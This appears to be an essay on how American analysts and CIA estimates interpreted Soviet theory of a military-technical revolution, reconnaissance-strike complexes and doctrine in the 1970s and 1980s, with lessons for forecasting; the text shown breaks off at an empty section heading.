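# How American analysts read Soviet writing on a military-technical revolution, and what it teaches about forecasting rival military AI

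## What Soviet officers wrote and how Americans came to read it

The military-technical revolution was a Soviet theory about how new technology changes war. Officers of the General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, developed it between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. They held that sensors, computers and precision weapons were about to transform conventional (non-nuclear) war as thoroughly as tanks and aircraft had before 1945. American analysts read their work closely, partly in Russian and partly in government translations, hoping to learn what the Soviet Union would build and how it meant to fight. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and rival military power over the long term, began circulating a study of whether the Soviet theorists had been right, as Watts recounts in *The Maturing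 Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011). American writers came to call the idea a "revolution in military affairs".

### Three revolutions

Soviet theorists divided military history at the points where new weapons had forced armies to reorganise. According to the book chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, by the early 1970s they had identified two such points in the twentieth century. The first was mechanization, on the ground and in the air, which led to the theory of deep armoured offensives and to the strategic bombing of the Second World War. The second was the arrival of nuclear weapons and missiles in the early 1950s. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments study for the Pentagon, gives slightly different dates. It starts the mechanized revolution in the First World War and says the nuclear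 one matured only in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union drew roughly level with the United States. By those dates, the new weapons took twenty years or more to dominate war in both cases.

The theorists announced the third revolution in the mid-1970s. It rested on microelectronics, lasers and remote control, and they paid particular attention to computers that would help commanders make decisions and to longer-range guided munitions. Several officers wrote the theory, and its best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 until he lost the post in September 1984. In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, a paper for the Center for Naval Analyses, FitzGerald (1986) traced the theme to a 1971 newspaper article in which Ogarkov urged officers to notice "the shoots of what is new" and put them into practice.

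The theory developed as Soviet planners reconsidered nuclear war. In the 1950s and 1960s they expected the next war to begin with a nuclear missile exchange. By the early 1980s they recognised that neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and they argued that a future war might well stay conventional. In such a war, a weapon that could do the job of a nuclear weapon without starting a nuclear war would be very valuable.

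In an interview on 9 May 1984 with *Red Star*, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, Marshal Ogarkov said that changes in conventional weapons made it possible to raise their destructive potential "by at least an order of magnitude" (at least tenfold), bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. He added that longer ranges could draw a country's whole territory into the fighting at once. A year later, James Tegnelia, the Pentagon official in charge of new conventional weapons, quoted the passage while making the case for American ones. He took it as full Soviet recognition of what such weapons could do (Tegnelia 1985, in *Emerging Technology for Conventional Deterrence*).

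Ogarkov's number is hard to check because he gave no unit or date in that sentence, and "destructive potential" could mean area covered, targets hit per sortie or something else. The nearest later measurement came after the 1991 Gulf War, when a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, estimated that guided munitions were 12 to 20 times more effective than unguided ones for each target killed. By that measure, which the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments cites, Ogarkov had the scale about right. However, the evidence came from American aircraft, and he had not said which country's aircraft would provide it.

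### How a reconnaissance-strike complex works

The reconnaissance-strike complex (Russian abbreviation RUK) was central to the theory. It linked sensors, a command post and long-range precision weapons so closely that a force could find a target and hit it within minutes. The RUK used missiles and aircraft, while a shorter-range version, the reconnaissance-fire complex (ROK), used guns and rocket launchers. *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990), a study for the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, describes a complex as a set of parts that a commander assembles for a particular task, not as a single machine or permanent unit. The same reconnaissance aircraft or missile battery may serve another complex at the same time.

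A strike begins with finding the target, and Soviet writers expected aircraft to supply up to 80 per cent of the information for a battle. Radar on two Soviet types could search up to 150 kilometres beyond the front line. Cameras located a target as accurately as a large-scale map, but developing the film could take up to three hours after landing. Conditions in Europe allowed reconnaissance from very high altitude on only 15 to 20 days a year.

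The aircraft then transmits its findings to a command post, ideally over a data link with almost no delay. There a person or computer decides which target matters most, which weapon can reach it, and what settings the weapon needs. The command post must also know exactly where its own launchers are, because an error in their position shifts every shot. Vego counts a system for fixing the complex's own position among the complex's four basic components. After the strike, aircraft are used to look again, report the damage and choose targets for the next round.

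Older practice was slower because it called for reconnoitring a target twice, once before planning the strike and again just before delivering it. In the interval, a tank unit could drive away. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 10 kilometres if 20 minutes pass between detection and impact, but only 1 kilometre if 2 minutes pass. If nobody knows which way it turned, it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius. The area of the circle grows with the square of the time, so cutting the time to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth.

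| Time from detection to impact | Distance moved at 30 km/h | Area in which the vehicle may be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 km | about 314 km² |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | about 79 km² |
| 6 minutes | 3 km | about 28 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1 km | about 3 km² |

Vego gives a norm of no more than 6 to 10 minutes for the cycle, with artillery fire arriving after 2 minutes in favourable conditions. In 6 to 10 minutes, a moving vehicle would be three to five kilometres from where the sensor saw it, and an ordinary shell fired at that spot would land far from it. A complex therefore needed a radar that kept tracking the vehicle during the missile's flight, a warhead that could search for it on arrival, or preferably both.

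Each step also adds to the total time, so a faster missile does little for a strike that has already waited three hours for film. Similarly, Vego thought the Soviet complexes were probably less advanced than the American ones because of the well-known Soviet weakness in automated command and control.

### The American programmes behind the writing

The tracking radar and the searching warhead were American, and they were meant to counter the way the Soviet army planned to attack. In the 1960s Soviet planners had to scatter their forces to avoid offering a target for nuclear weapons, but also mass them for a breakthrough, so they arranged the army in echelons, one behind another. The first echelon would open gaps in NATO's defence, and the later ones would advance through them. By the mid-1970s NATO commanders had concluded that their outnumbered forces could not hold against this, so they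 looked for a way to hit the later echelons while these were still on their way to the front.

The Assault Breaker test programme combined airborne radar, missiles and submunitions. At the White Sands range, a radar called Pave Mover, mounted on an F-111 aircraft, detected and tracked armoured vehicles from a distance and guided missiles and aircraft toward them. The missiles were meant to release small submunitions that found tanks by their heat. Tegnelia reported in May 1985 that the tests had worked, but that JSTARS, the operational radar that grew out of them, was only then starting development. By that time, Soviet officers had been writing about such systems for years. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, American specialists later remarked that the Soviets had given the US military far more credit for Assault Breaker than it deserved.

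Two concepts for using such weapons appeared at about the same time. The US Army published AirLand Battle in 1982 as the new edition of its main field manual. Commanders were to fight the close battle at the front, protect their own rear, and attack deep into the enemy's rear, all at once, with ground offensives as well as long-range fire. NATO's concept, Follow-on Forces Attack, was narrower, and its final proposals had gone to the alliance's Military Committee in October 1981. It applied only to Europe, overlapped with AirLand Battle only in the deep attack, and had the defensive purpose of thinning out the forces that reached NATO's line. The Soviet General Staff never treated the difference as very important, because either concept meant attacks on its second echelon.

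Some Western critics doubted that there would be a second echelon to hit, because the Soviets were experimenting with operational manoeuvre groups, armoured formations that would drive into NATO's rear early in the war, before deep strikes could catch them. Tegnelia replied that the Soviet rear had a limited number of roads, bridges and airfields, so some forces would always have to wait behind others, whatever the tactics. That is a fair point, but NATO might still not have been able to find and hit the waiting forces in time.

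*The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* traces the theory to two Soviet discussions that merged. One, about how science was changing war in general, began around the mid-1970s, before the Western concepts existed. The other, from the late 1970s, was about Western weapons and how to answer them. The term "reconnaissance-fire complex" appeared, obscurely, in 1979. When Soviet military journals began to define it and its longer-range counterpart in earnest, in 1983, they attributed the concept to the US military, and the Soviet military dictionary labelled it a foreign term. The Soviets had mistaken American tests for a finished system, while American specialists who read the Soviet articles treated the concept as a purely Soviet invention with no Western equivalent.

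### Doctrine, science and forecast

How much a foreign reader can learn from such an article depends on what sort of text it is, and the English term "military doctrine" can mislead. In American usage it means the principles by which forces guide their actions, roughly the contents of a field manual, but the Soviet term covered far more. *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* (Kipp, 1990) quotes a standard Soviet definition of doctrine as a system of views, "accepted in a state", on the aims and character of a possible war, on preparing the armed forces for it, and on the means of conducting it. Doctrine had a political side, which belonged to the Communist Party, and a military-technical side, which dealt with forces and methods. When the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, declared in 1987 that its doctrine was strictly defensive, some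 Western analysts looked for a changed field manual, others equated doctrine with defence policy as a whole, and others dismissed the declaration as propaganda. Kipp attributed part of the confusion to the mismatch of definitions.

In military science, by contrast, officers could disagree in print. According to FitzGerald, one group of Soviet authors argued during the 1960s that nuclear war had become so destructive that victory in it had no meaning. From late 1965, a rival group replied that technology would eventually produce a defence against nuclear missiles. An American who had read only the first group would have badly misjudged the Soviet weapons programme, since the second group's view appears to have shaped it until the late 1970s.

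Forecasting was an officially recognized branch of Soviet military science with its own methods. The Soviet Army Studies Office's *The Methodology of Foresight and Forecasting in Soviet Military Affairs* quotes two Soviet authors who in 1977 called military science "the science of future war". Forecasters learned from Marxist philosophy to distrust straight trend lines and to look for the point at which many small changes add up to a leap. Tanks, for example, amount to mechanized warfare only once there are enough of them. The announcement of a third revolution was a judgement of this kind.

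Soviet writers also insisted that foresight was a tool commanders and planners used to change what happened, unlike prediction, which they took to describe an outcome that will happen whether or not anyone acts. FitzGerald describes Marshal Ogarkov as lobbying, year after year, for the armed forces to take up new technology in time, so a statement from him that conventional weapons can become ten times as destructive is partly a forecast and partly an argument for buying them.

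### What Americans could read

A surprising amount of Soviet military writing was on open sale. Vego, who used only unclassified sources, worked from the eight-volume Soviet military encyclopedia, two editions of the military dictionary, a textbook on tactics and several professional journals. One journal, *Foreign Military Review*, was devoted to other countries' armies and carried most of the Soviet writing on Western strike complexes. Vego also read an East German military journal in a Stuttgart library and found it invaluable for working out what the Soviets thought.

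Readers who didn't know Russian depended on the US government's translators. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service carried Ogarkov's interview in a *Daily Report* dated the same day as the *Red Star* issue that published it. Its partner, the Joint Publications Research Service, translated whole books and runs of journals. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *USSR Report* (1983) of 27 September 1983, devoted to the journal *Communist of the Armed Forces*, was number 1,797 in the military affairs series, and anyone could obtain it. Other translations went only to officials, including that of Soviet Marshal Kulikov's book *The Collective Defense of Socialism* (1982). Ogarkov wrote again after losing office. The English translation, *Marshal Ogarkov Writes on Victory Anniversary* (Ogarkov, 1984), was ready on 21 November 1984 and reached American readers as an annex to the regular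 service.

The material passed from the translators to a small number of specialists, and from them to the commands. The Center for Naval Analyses sent FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987) to the headquarters of the Atlantic and Pacific fleets, to naval intelligence and to the Naval War College, among others. Few of those recipients would have seen the Soviet articles themselves.

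The General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*, was harder to get. Its circulation was restricted, and Soviet officers wrote in it for one another, which gives a foreign reader less reason to suspect propaganda. Some of it did reach the West. The Soviet Army Studies Office could cite an article from March 1967, and the American scholar Raymond Garthoff found clear endorsements of mutual deterrence in the journal. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* reports that from 1980 the classified issues carried many articles on Western weapons and searching discussions of AirLand Battle. A five-volume classified work, drafted under General Danilevich of the General Staff with comments from most of the senior leadership, set out how Soviet forces were to conduct operations of every kind. A text's authority is how far it binds or reflects the institution, judged by its genre and by who wrote,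 published and approved it. Danilevich's volumes had more authority than the journal or any newspaper interview, but analysts who worked from the open press had the interviews and not the volumes.

Soviet officers wrote freely about American systems but, as Vego noted, never directly about their own. In a foreword to Vego's study, Kipp traced this habit to a policy from the 1920s of studying foreign technology in public, hiding Soviet technology, and debating concepts before admitting to the equipment. American analysts therefore learned to read statements about "US doctrine" as a safe way for Soviet authors to discuss Soviet plans. In early 1986, for example, an author in *Foreign Military Review* warned that the threat of a surprise conventional attack on the Warsaw Pact would grow for as long as the West kept improving its weapons. FitzGerald inferred from this that the threat to NATO,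 "it would seem", would grow as the Soviets improved theirs.

That must sometimes have been correct. But an officer who was honestly worried about Assault Breaker, one who was hinting at a Soviet equivalent, and one who wanted a bigger budget would all have written the same article. Vego wrote that there was "little doubt" that the Soviets had complexes of their own, but the journals alone could not have justified that confidence.

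### Four questions

A forecaster who starts from such writing has to answer four questions: whether the technology will change war, whether the rival intends to adopt it, whether the rival will field it (put it into regular units in useful numbers), and whether it will work in battle. Each answer depends on different facts, and the officer who writes the article is better placed to know some of them than others.

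Whether the technology will change war depends mostly on physics, engineering and tactics, and a good theorist can judge it from published tests, including the enemy's. Intention depends on decisions by political and military leaders, which an author may report, anticipate or merely hope for. Fielding depends on factories, budgets and trained people, which General Staff theorists had no special ability to predict. The 6-to-10-minute cycle was a requirement, so it is not evidence of how a complex would perform in battle. Soviet authors also wrote that a complex must survive enemy fire and jamming, which shows that they knew of the problem but not that anyone had solved it.

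An older Soviet example dates from 1929, when the theorist Vladimir Triandafillov published a book forecasting future operations, which became a model for later Soviet work. He judged that mass mechanized warfare would dominate future battlefields, as it later did, and that the advanced economies of the West could already wage it. He thought Eastern Europe, including the Soviet Union, could not, because its armies drew on what he called a "peasant rear". As long as that lasted, machines would only supplement traditional forces. A foreign analyst who took only the vision of mechanized war from the book would have credited the Red Army with a capacity that Triandafillov said it lacked. But an analyst who relied on his assessment of Soviet limits would soon have been wrong as well, because under Stalin the state reorganised the economy for war and mass mechanized forces became the army's main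 instrument.

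## The intelligence estimates of the early 1980s

American intelligence agencies could read more of this writing than any outside specialist, because they had restricted Soviet material as well as the open press. In *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, the strategic studies scholar Dima Adamsky writes that the agencies noticed the Soviet theory early and described it accurately, but failed for about a decade to see what it meant.

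### What the agencies translated and detected

By the mid-1970s, analysts knew in general terms how the Soviet armed forces developed a new concept. Officers debated it in print and at conferences, and the forces tested it in exercises. The CIA had translated articles from *Military Thought*, the General Staff's restricted journal. In 1974 it circulated a translation of the Soviet book *Scientific-Technical Progress and the Revolution in Military Affairs*. A 1981 special report covered Soviet methods of military forecasting, including what they implied about the revolution then under way.

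From the late 1970s the agencies also followed Soviet efforts to acquire Western microelectronics, computers and signal-processing equipment, legally or illegally. According to Adamsky, analysts connected these efforts with the theory of a military-technical revolution. Precision weapons needed microprocessors, Soviet industry was behind in making them, and the chief of the General Staff wanted the weapons. The efforts were better evidence of intention than a journal article, since stealing a computer design requires a state to spend money and risk agents. However, the Soviet Union would have wanted microelectronics for its nuclear missiles and air defences anyway.

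In a series of estimates from the early 1980s, the CIA described the complexes, which it called "reconnaissance-strike organizations". It correctly listed their parts, placed them in armies and divisions, and regarded them as the main trend in the development of Soviet forces. It also cited Soviet concern about the American Assault Breaker tests as a motive.

### The airbase estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, issued under the authority of the Director of Central Intelligence. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Nonnuclear Threat to NATO Airbases in Central Europe* (1985) is the January 1985 version of an October 1984 estimate with the same title. It assessed how badly the Warsaw Pact could damage NATO's airfields without nuclear weapons. The agencies expected massed air raids over several days, for which the Pact could draw on 2,600 to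 4,100 aircraft.

The reconnaissance-strike complex gets one numbered paragraph and a few sentences in the summary. The drafters wrote that the Soviets had been experimenting with it for several years. It appeared to be a response to Western long-range systems that delivered precision munitions, and it could operate on its own against targets that appeared during a battle. The drafters believed it was meant to attack "critical mobile targets". They thought the Soviets were unlikely to use it against airfields, because the Soviets already knew where virtually all of NATO's airfields were.

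That reasoning was sound, because a runway does not move and attacking one does not require the complex's speed. Closing a runway takes an accurate missile with a suitable warhead. The drafters found that the Scud and the SS-22 were too inaccurate, and that the SS-21 could not reach most airfields from behind the border. They expected the SS-23, half of whose warheads would land within 50 metres of the aiming point, to pose a greater threat between 1985 and 1995.

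The drafters expected air raid operations through 1995 to differ from current ones "only by degree". In the same part of the summary, they forecast air-launched missiles with longer range and better accuracy, bombs with electro-optical seekers, better sensors for bad weather, large-scale use of digital links to computers on board aircraft, and fewer aircraft being able to do the same damage. The drafters had therefore listed all the main elements of the Soviet theory, which were sensors, links and precision weapons. But they considered how each would improve an air raid, while a Soviet theorist would have asked about their combined effect.

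The phrase "only by degree" referred just to Soviet raids on airfields. The CIA's *Soviet Ground Forces Trends* (1984), written with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army, is a better source for a judgment on war in general, because the ground forces owned the guns and many of the missiles that a complex would use. It reported that the Soviets seemed to see NATO's deep-strike weapons as a threat to their whole way of fighting and were experimenting with concepts for overcoming it. It also quoted Marshal Ogarkov's statement that "a profound revolution" was taking place in military affairs. A few pages earlier, it stated that Soviet use of advanced weapons technology was not expected to invalidate its projections before 2000.

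### The "no revolution" judgment

The most damaging evidence in Adamsky's chapter is an American forecast of Soviet military power in the 1980s. It predicted that new technology, "whether developed or illegally acquired", would bring evolutionary improvements in individual systems, but that "not one of these technological developments or even their combination" would revolutionize modern warfare in the foreseeable future.

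The source of the passage is uncertain. Adamsky's description fits a CIA report of April 1981, *The Development of Soviet Military Power*, whose summary appears in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, but the match rests on subject and period, not wording. The report did take an evolutionary view. It argued that a modern weapon takes a decade or more to develop and test, so few weapons in early development in 1981 could reach Soviet units in significant numbers before 1990. The CIA believed it had already identified about 85 per cent of the new systems that would appear during the decade. It expected these, together with existing weapons and a few it could postulate, to make up well over 90 per cent of the weapons in the field in 1990.

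The words "or even their combination" are hard to defend. The Soviet theory was about such combinations, so the drafters were rejecting the theory itself. But the phrase "illegally acquired" suggests that they were thinking of technology in Soviet hands, and they could reasonably doubt that a Soviet army with stolen microchips would revolutionize war by 1990. As worded, the passage also ruled out the separate possibility that an American army might do so with its own microchips.

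The agencies were more careful in an estimate of Soviet military technology, NIE 11-12-83, whose summary is attached to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). They saw a low chance that an unanticipated Soviet advance in the next ten years would lead to "a revolutionary new capability" that threatened the West. They judged Soviet military technology to be about five years behind the West's overall, and Soviet computing to be 5 to 15 years behind American computing. They also thought it took 9 to 12 years to turn a major advance into an operational weapon. An advance made in 1983 would therefore reach the forces between 1992 and 1995, and weapons deployed before then would rest largely on the technology of 1975 to 1985.

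The estimate kept this claim about what the Soviet Union could do separate from any claim about war in general. It warned that a proper comparison would have to include actual advances in American technology, "which we have not studied here".

### Telling a description from a plan

Soviet journals described the complex as American, but American specialists called it Soviet. If the journals were describing NATO, a forecaster would expect the Soviets to defend themselves by spreading units out, jamming radars, and moving faster than the enemy could aim. If they were describing a Soviet project, a forecaster would expect the Soviets to link their own radars and missiles in the same way. The journals' use of the word "American" could not settle the question, because Soviet authors did not write directly about their own equipment.

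The CIA's airbase estimate combined the two readings by treating the complex as a Soviet system that answered a Western one. This was probably the best reading available, and it fits the order of events, since the American tests came before the detailed Soviet articles. But it depended on the claim that the Soviets were experimenting, and the paragraph on the complex gives no unit, exercise or date. Experiments also need not lead to fielding, since an army may build a copy of an enemy system to learn how to defeat it, or test several ideas and buy none of them.

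*Warsaw Pact Air Forces* (1985), a CIA assessment from the same month, draws on stronger evidence, using classified Soviet and Warsaw Pact writings to trace a change in the Pact's plans for the air war. In the mid-1970s the Pact intended to defeat NATO's air forces in two days with three massive blows. By the end of the decade, senior Soviet officers were writing that surprise would be hard to achieve and that their own air forces lacked the firepower. They came to expect two or three times as many massed raids and at least four or five times as much firepower.

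In these writings, Soviet officers discussed their own forces and admitted weaknesses, with no foreign audience to impress. The analysts could compare the writings with events in 1980 and 1981, when the Soviets reorganised their air and air defence forces, created a wartime headquarters for the whole theatre, and doubled the number of bomber regiments assigned to strategic aviation opposite NATO. The additional bombers were evidence that the officers were not just describing NATO's air forces.

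Evidence from outside the texts helps only if it fits one explanation better than the other. A CIA paper (1983) reported that Soviet divisions were enlarging their reconnaissance battalions, which a division preparing to use a complex would want to do. But the paper attributed the wider reorganisation to the need to fight through dense antitank defences, manoeuvre around flanks and exploit sudden openings. Larger reconnaissance units would help with all of these.

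| What an analyst might see | If the officers are describing NATO | If they are planning a Soviet complex |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on the parts and range of American systems | Likely | Likely |
| Advice on hiding from such systems or jamming them | Likely | Likely, since the threat remains |
| Larger reconnaissance battalions | Possible for other reasons | Likely |
| Staff instructions assigning Soviet launchers to Soviet radars | Unlikely | Likely |
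| Repeated exercises linking a Soviet radar, command post and missile unit | Possible, to practise defence | Likely |
| Factory orders for the data links, and crews trained to use them | Very unlikely | Likely, if the plan has money |

The evidence in the rows near the top was the easiest to find in the early 1980s but the least useful for judging Soviet plans. Factory orders would have been the most useful, but they come late, when a forecast has lost much of its value as a warning.

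The CIA's *Current Developments in Soviet Military Doctrine* (1985), an unsigned draft talk for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, distinguished doctrine from military literature, debate and science. It argued for giving priority to behaviour, because doctrine showed itself more in "purposeful military behavior" than in Soviet statements. That is a good rule for judging what a state has already decided, but it is less useful for spotting an idea the state has not yet acted on, which is the main reason for reading the journals.

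### Soviet anxiety as a reason to invest

According to Adamsky, senior Defense Department officials in the early 1980s also noticed from the Soviet texts that Western "reconnaissance-strike capabilities" made Moscow uncomfortable, and concluded that the United States should invest more in them.

The US Army took the same approach with tactics and equipment. In November 1982, its intelligence staff produced a secret study, the *Soviet Battlefield Development Plan*, for the command responsible for training and doctrine. Clay Katsky, writing for the National Security Archive, quotes the study's preface, which expressed the hope that planners would "exploit our understanding of Soviet doctrine and force modernization" to gain advantages in weapons, training and tactics.

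The CIA's 1985 draft talk has the fullest version of the argument. Ogarkov and General Makhmut Gareyev, a first deputy chief of the General Staff, had both written about Western weapons in a tone the speaker found newly anxious. Gareyev had called for rethinking the fundamental problems of Soviet defence. The speaker concluded that American missile defence and the new weapons against armour cast doubt on the long-term value of the tank and the long-range ballistic missile, the two "darlings" of Soviet offensive power. The Soviet Union would need a great deal of money and technical effort to counter these systems when its economy was already under strain.

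An official deciding what to buy wants to know what the rival fears and how much a response would cost, while a forecaster wants to know what the rival will build and whether it will work. Soviet officers overrated Assault Breaker, which gave forecasters a reason to trust them less on the state of Western weapons. The same error was useful to the official, because a General Staff spends money when it prepares against a weapon that is not yet ready.

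However, this use of the texts can become circular. Ogarkov pointed to advances in conventional weapons to argue for Soviet modernization, and Tegnelia then pointed to Ogarkov to argue for American modernization. Each man could treat the other side's alarm as independent support, though it added no evidence about how the weapons would perform in battle. The draft talk also suggests that Ogarkov had Western readers in mind, and an officer who knows that the enemy reads him can exaggerate his alarm. An official who wants to make Moscow uncomfortable does not have to decide whether war is about to change, which may help explain how officials could cite the Soviet theory for years without examining it.

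### How the estimates did on the four questions

The agencies were too cautious about whether the technology would change war. The 1991 Gulf War fit the Soviet theorists' views much better than it fit the expectation of only evolutionary improvement. The passage that Adamsky quotes is the clearest failure. The airbase and technology estimates are less clear failures because they dealt with Soviet forces, which did not fight in that war.

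The estimates did better on Soviet intentions, though they did not all agree. By Adamsky's account, CIA analysts judged that the Soviets meant to use precision weapons to change the structure and combat potential of their whole force. The CIA's ground forces study admitted to having "no direct evidence of Soviet plans" for the forces' future size, composition or organization. It inferred the plans from past behaviour, likely resources and what Soviet planners seemed to need, and it expected the tank to remain the centre of the Soviet offensive for the rest of the century. These views are compatible if the General Staff wanted precision weapons to help the tanks get through, and judging by the evidence in the estimates, it probably did.

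The estimates' record on fielding is often considered their best part, and it was good for the type and quality of Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union did not put complexes into regular service in useful numbers before it collapsed. The CIA also identified the right kind of obstacle in its technology estimate. It judged that Soviet research organisations had probably become better at developing advanced weapons than Soviet industry was at producing them, and problems were already disrupting production of the T-72 tank and the MiG-31 aircraft.

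The estimates were less accurate about dates and quantities. The airbase estimate expected a ground-launched cruise missile, the SSC-X-4, to enter service in 1985 or 1986, but the December 1987 U.S.-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles listed it as tested but not deployed. The same treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23 missiles, which were expected to become a growing threat to airfields. The ground forces study projected that the Soviet army, which had ceased to exist by 1992, would grow from 213 divisions to about 234 by 2000 and add nine larger army corps. The Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed and expected the number of divisions to stop at 218.

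The projection assumed that the Soviet economy would grow by about 2 per cent a year until 2000, and it depended on that assumption more than on anything Soviet officers had written. It would be unfair to blame a weapons analyst in 1984 for not foreseeing the end of the Soviet Union. The analysts did consider a large cut in the army, which they thought would probably take a new leader strong enough to overrule the military. That is roughly what happened in December 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced a reduction of 500,000 troops. The analysts also admitted that they tended to forecast new weapons earlier, and in larger numbers, than the Soviets deployed them. A forecaster can correct for such a bias by predicting later dates and smaller numbers.

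Some of the success on fielding was also too easy, because most weapons in any large army in 1990 were bound to be types that existed in 1981 or were well into development. A complex links weapons, many of them old, so the forecast that over 90 per cent would be familiar types could have come true even if the Soviets had carried out their revolution in full. An analyst who counted tanks and missiles might not have noticed the change. The technology estimate was a better guide because it reported weaknesses in Soviet computers and networks, which a complex could not do without.

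The agencies took seriously the question of how Soviet forces would perform in battle, though no war tested their views. The CIA's air forces assessment described the General Staff's planning figures for aircraft losses as highly optimistic. The airbase estimate said that heavy losses could force the Soviets to cancel the air operation after one or two massed raids, and that their command system limited the size of the force they could direct. Neither paper assessed how well the complex itself would work against jamming or under attack.

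### Adamsky's criticism and the case for the analysts

Adamsky writes that American analysts had a wealth of information but a "poverty of comprehension", which he attributes to American strategic culture. In his view, they studied problems piece by piece, so they saw individual missiles but missed the new kind of war. They also measured Soviet ideas by American standards and looked first for technical solutions. He notes a few exceptions, chiefly Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment and General William Odom, who headed Army intelligence when it produced the 1982 battlefield study.

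The airbase estimate, with its list of separate improvements, supports the first part of this criticism. But the way the agencies divided their work explains much of the same evidence without appealing to culture. The technology behind the revolution was mostly American, and the analysts who worked on the technology estimate had not studied American technology. They could say how far behind Soviet computers were, but not what would happen when the side with the better computers put the Soviet ideas into practice. Marshall's office was set up to compare both sides, so its staff could study that question as part of their normal work.

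The analysts also wrote for readers with practical needs, such as a NATO commander who was deciding how many aircraft shelters to build and wanted to know what could hit the airfields by 1995. If the analysts had treated Soviet articles as a programme, they would have warned that commander about a system the Soviets never fielded in useful numbers. Adamsky's criticism is stronger when the readers are the Pentagon's own planners, who were buying the sensors and missiles and had to decide how to organise American forces to use them. A forecast that even a combination of new technologies would not revolutionize war was bad advice for that decision, and it went further than a study of Soviet forces could justify.

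## Inferring a Soviet decision to prepare for conventional war

The intelligence agencies had tried to work out what Soviet officers were testing. A few outside analysts were bolder and tried to date a secret decision from changes in published wording. In January 1987 FitzGerald, at the Center for Naval Analyses, argued that in 1977 the Soviet Union had adopted "an independent conventional war option" as a long-term goal for its armed forces.

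The claim depends mostly on the word "independent". Soviet planners already expected a war in Europe to open with some conventional fighting before one side used nuclear weapons. An independent option meant preparing to win a whole war without using nuclear weapons, while each side kept its nuclear forces in reserve as a threat. If FitzGerald was right, the precision weapons in Marshal Ogarkov's articles had a definite role in such a war.

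### The Tula speech and the formulas

FitzGerald started from a speech that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gave in the city of Tula in January 1977. Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union was not seeking military superiority in order to deliver a first strike. FitzGerald read this as a technical statement, though many Western readers would have taken it for propaganda. By her account, "first strike" meant an attack that, combined with strong defences, would spare the attacker serious damage, and Brezhnev was conceding that neither side could achieve it. That concession ended the 1960s argument over whether a nuclear war could be won. Nikol'skiy, one of the pessimists, republished his old thesis after the speech, which she counted among the clearest signs of the change.

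FitzGerald then tracked particular phrases across authors and years. Soviet officers reused whole paragraphs from one publication to the next, so a missing sentence stood out. In 1978 Ogarkov wrote that new means of attack always lead to new means of defence, and that this applied fully to nuclear missiles. He repeated the passage in his 1982 book with a few words added. In his 1985 book he dropped the sentences about nuclear missiles and wrote instead that defence had at one stage "balanced" offence to some degree. FitzGerald suggested that he might no longer see any military use in improving nuclear missiles. She was right to be tentative, since he could also have cut the sentences simply because he was tired of repeating them.

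Other changes are harder to attribute to chance. Soviet writers listed the branches of their armed forces in a fixed order, with the Strategic Missile Troops first. In 1981 Ogarkov instead put "strategic nuclear forces" first, a category that also included submarines and bombers. Sokolov, who later became defence minister, did the same in 1983 and 1984, as did General Shabanov in 1985. FitzGerald saw this as part of a wider pattern in which nuclear weapons became a deterrent separate from the rest of the forces. She also recorded that nobody added the words "of the Armed Forces", the standard label for an official branch, and this omission counts against reading too much into the change.

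### One inference in full

The argument for an independent conventional option runs through six steps.

1. At Tula in January 1977, Brezhnev renounces superiority for a first strike. Ogarkov, newly promoted to chief of the General Staff, repeats the formula a month later.
2. In a 1979 encyclopedia article, Ogarkov writes that Soviet strategy assumes a world war may be fought "for a certain period of time with conventional weapons alone". He adds that a widening war "could lead" to nuclear escalation. In 1982 he calls it "impossible" to keep a nuclear war limited. FitzGerald notes the contrast, since "could" implies "might not".
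3. Ogarkov's account of American plans grows. In 1979 the United States is considering a long conventional war. By 1982 it can fight one in Europe, across Asia and at sea. In 1985, for the first time since 1979, he leaves out the usual charge that it relies mainly on nuclear weapons.
4. Other officers agree. Marshal Ustinov, the defence minister, accuses Washington in 1981 of planning a protracted non-nuclear conflict. In 1986 Lieutenant-Colonel Sidorov writes that NATO once saw limited war in Europe as a stage on the way to general war, and now recognises it as an independent kind of war.
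5. Soviet writers often use "U.S. doctrine" as a "foil" for their own, so these statements also describe Soviet plans.
6. Marshal Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, writes in 1985 that Soviet military science takes the Western trend into account in training troops.

FitzGerald concluded that the Soviet Union had adopted the same option and dated the decision to the year of the speech and the promotion.

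The inference depends mostly on the fifth step. The word "independent" comes from Sidorov, who was writing about NATO nine years after the supposed decision. The formula from Tula concerns nuclear superiority and does not mention conventional war, and Brezhnev could have had other reasons for using it, such as to get an arms treaty or reassure the West. The 1979 article is the only passage here that openly describes Soviet strategy on the point, and it describes a conventional phase. Its key verb had not changed by 1985, when Ogarkov again wrote that a conventional war "could escalate", so by the method's own standards that formula had not shifted and there was no change to assign a date to. FitzGerald also supported several of her statements about a Soviet consensus by citing her own forthcoming books, which her readers could not yet check.

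Government files contained a warning about the fifth step. In October 1977 the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Commentary on NATO Concepts for War in Central Europe* reported that Pact writers had described NATO's plans differently over time and to different audiences. A new description of NATO might therefore reflect a new audience.

### Exercises and nuclear plans

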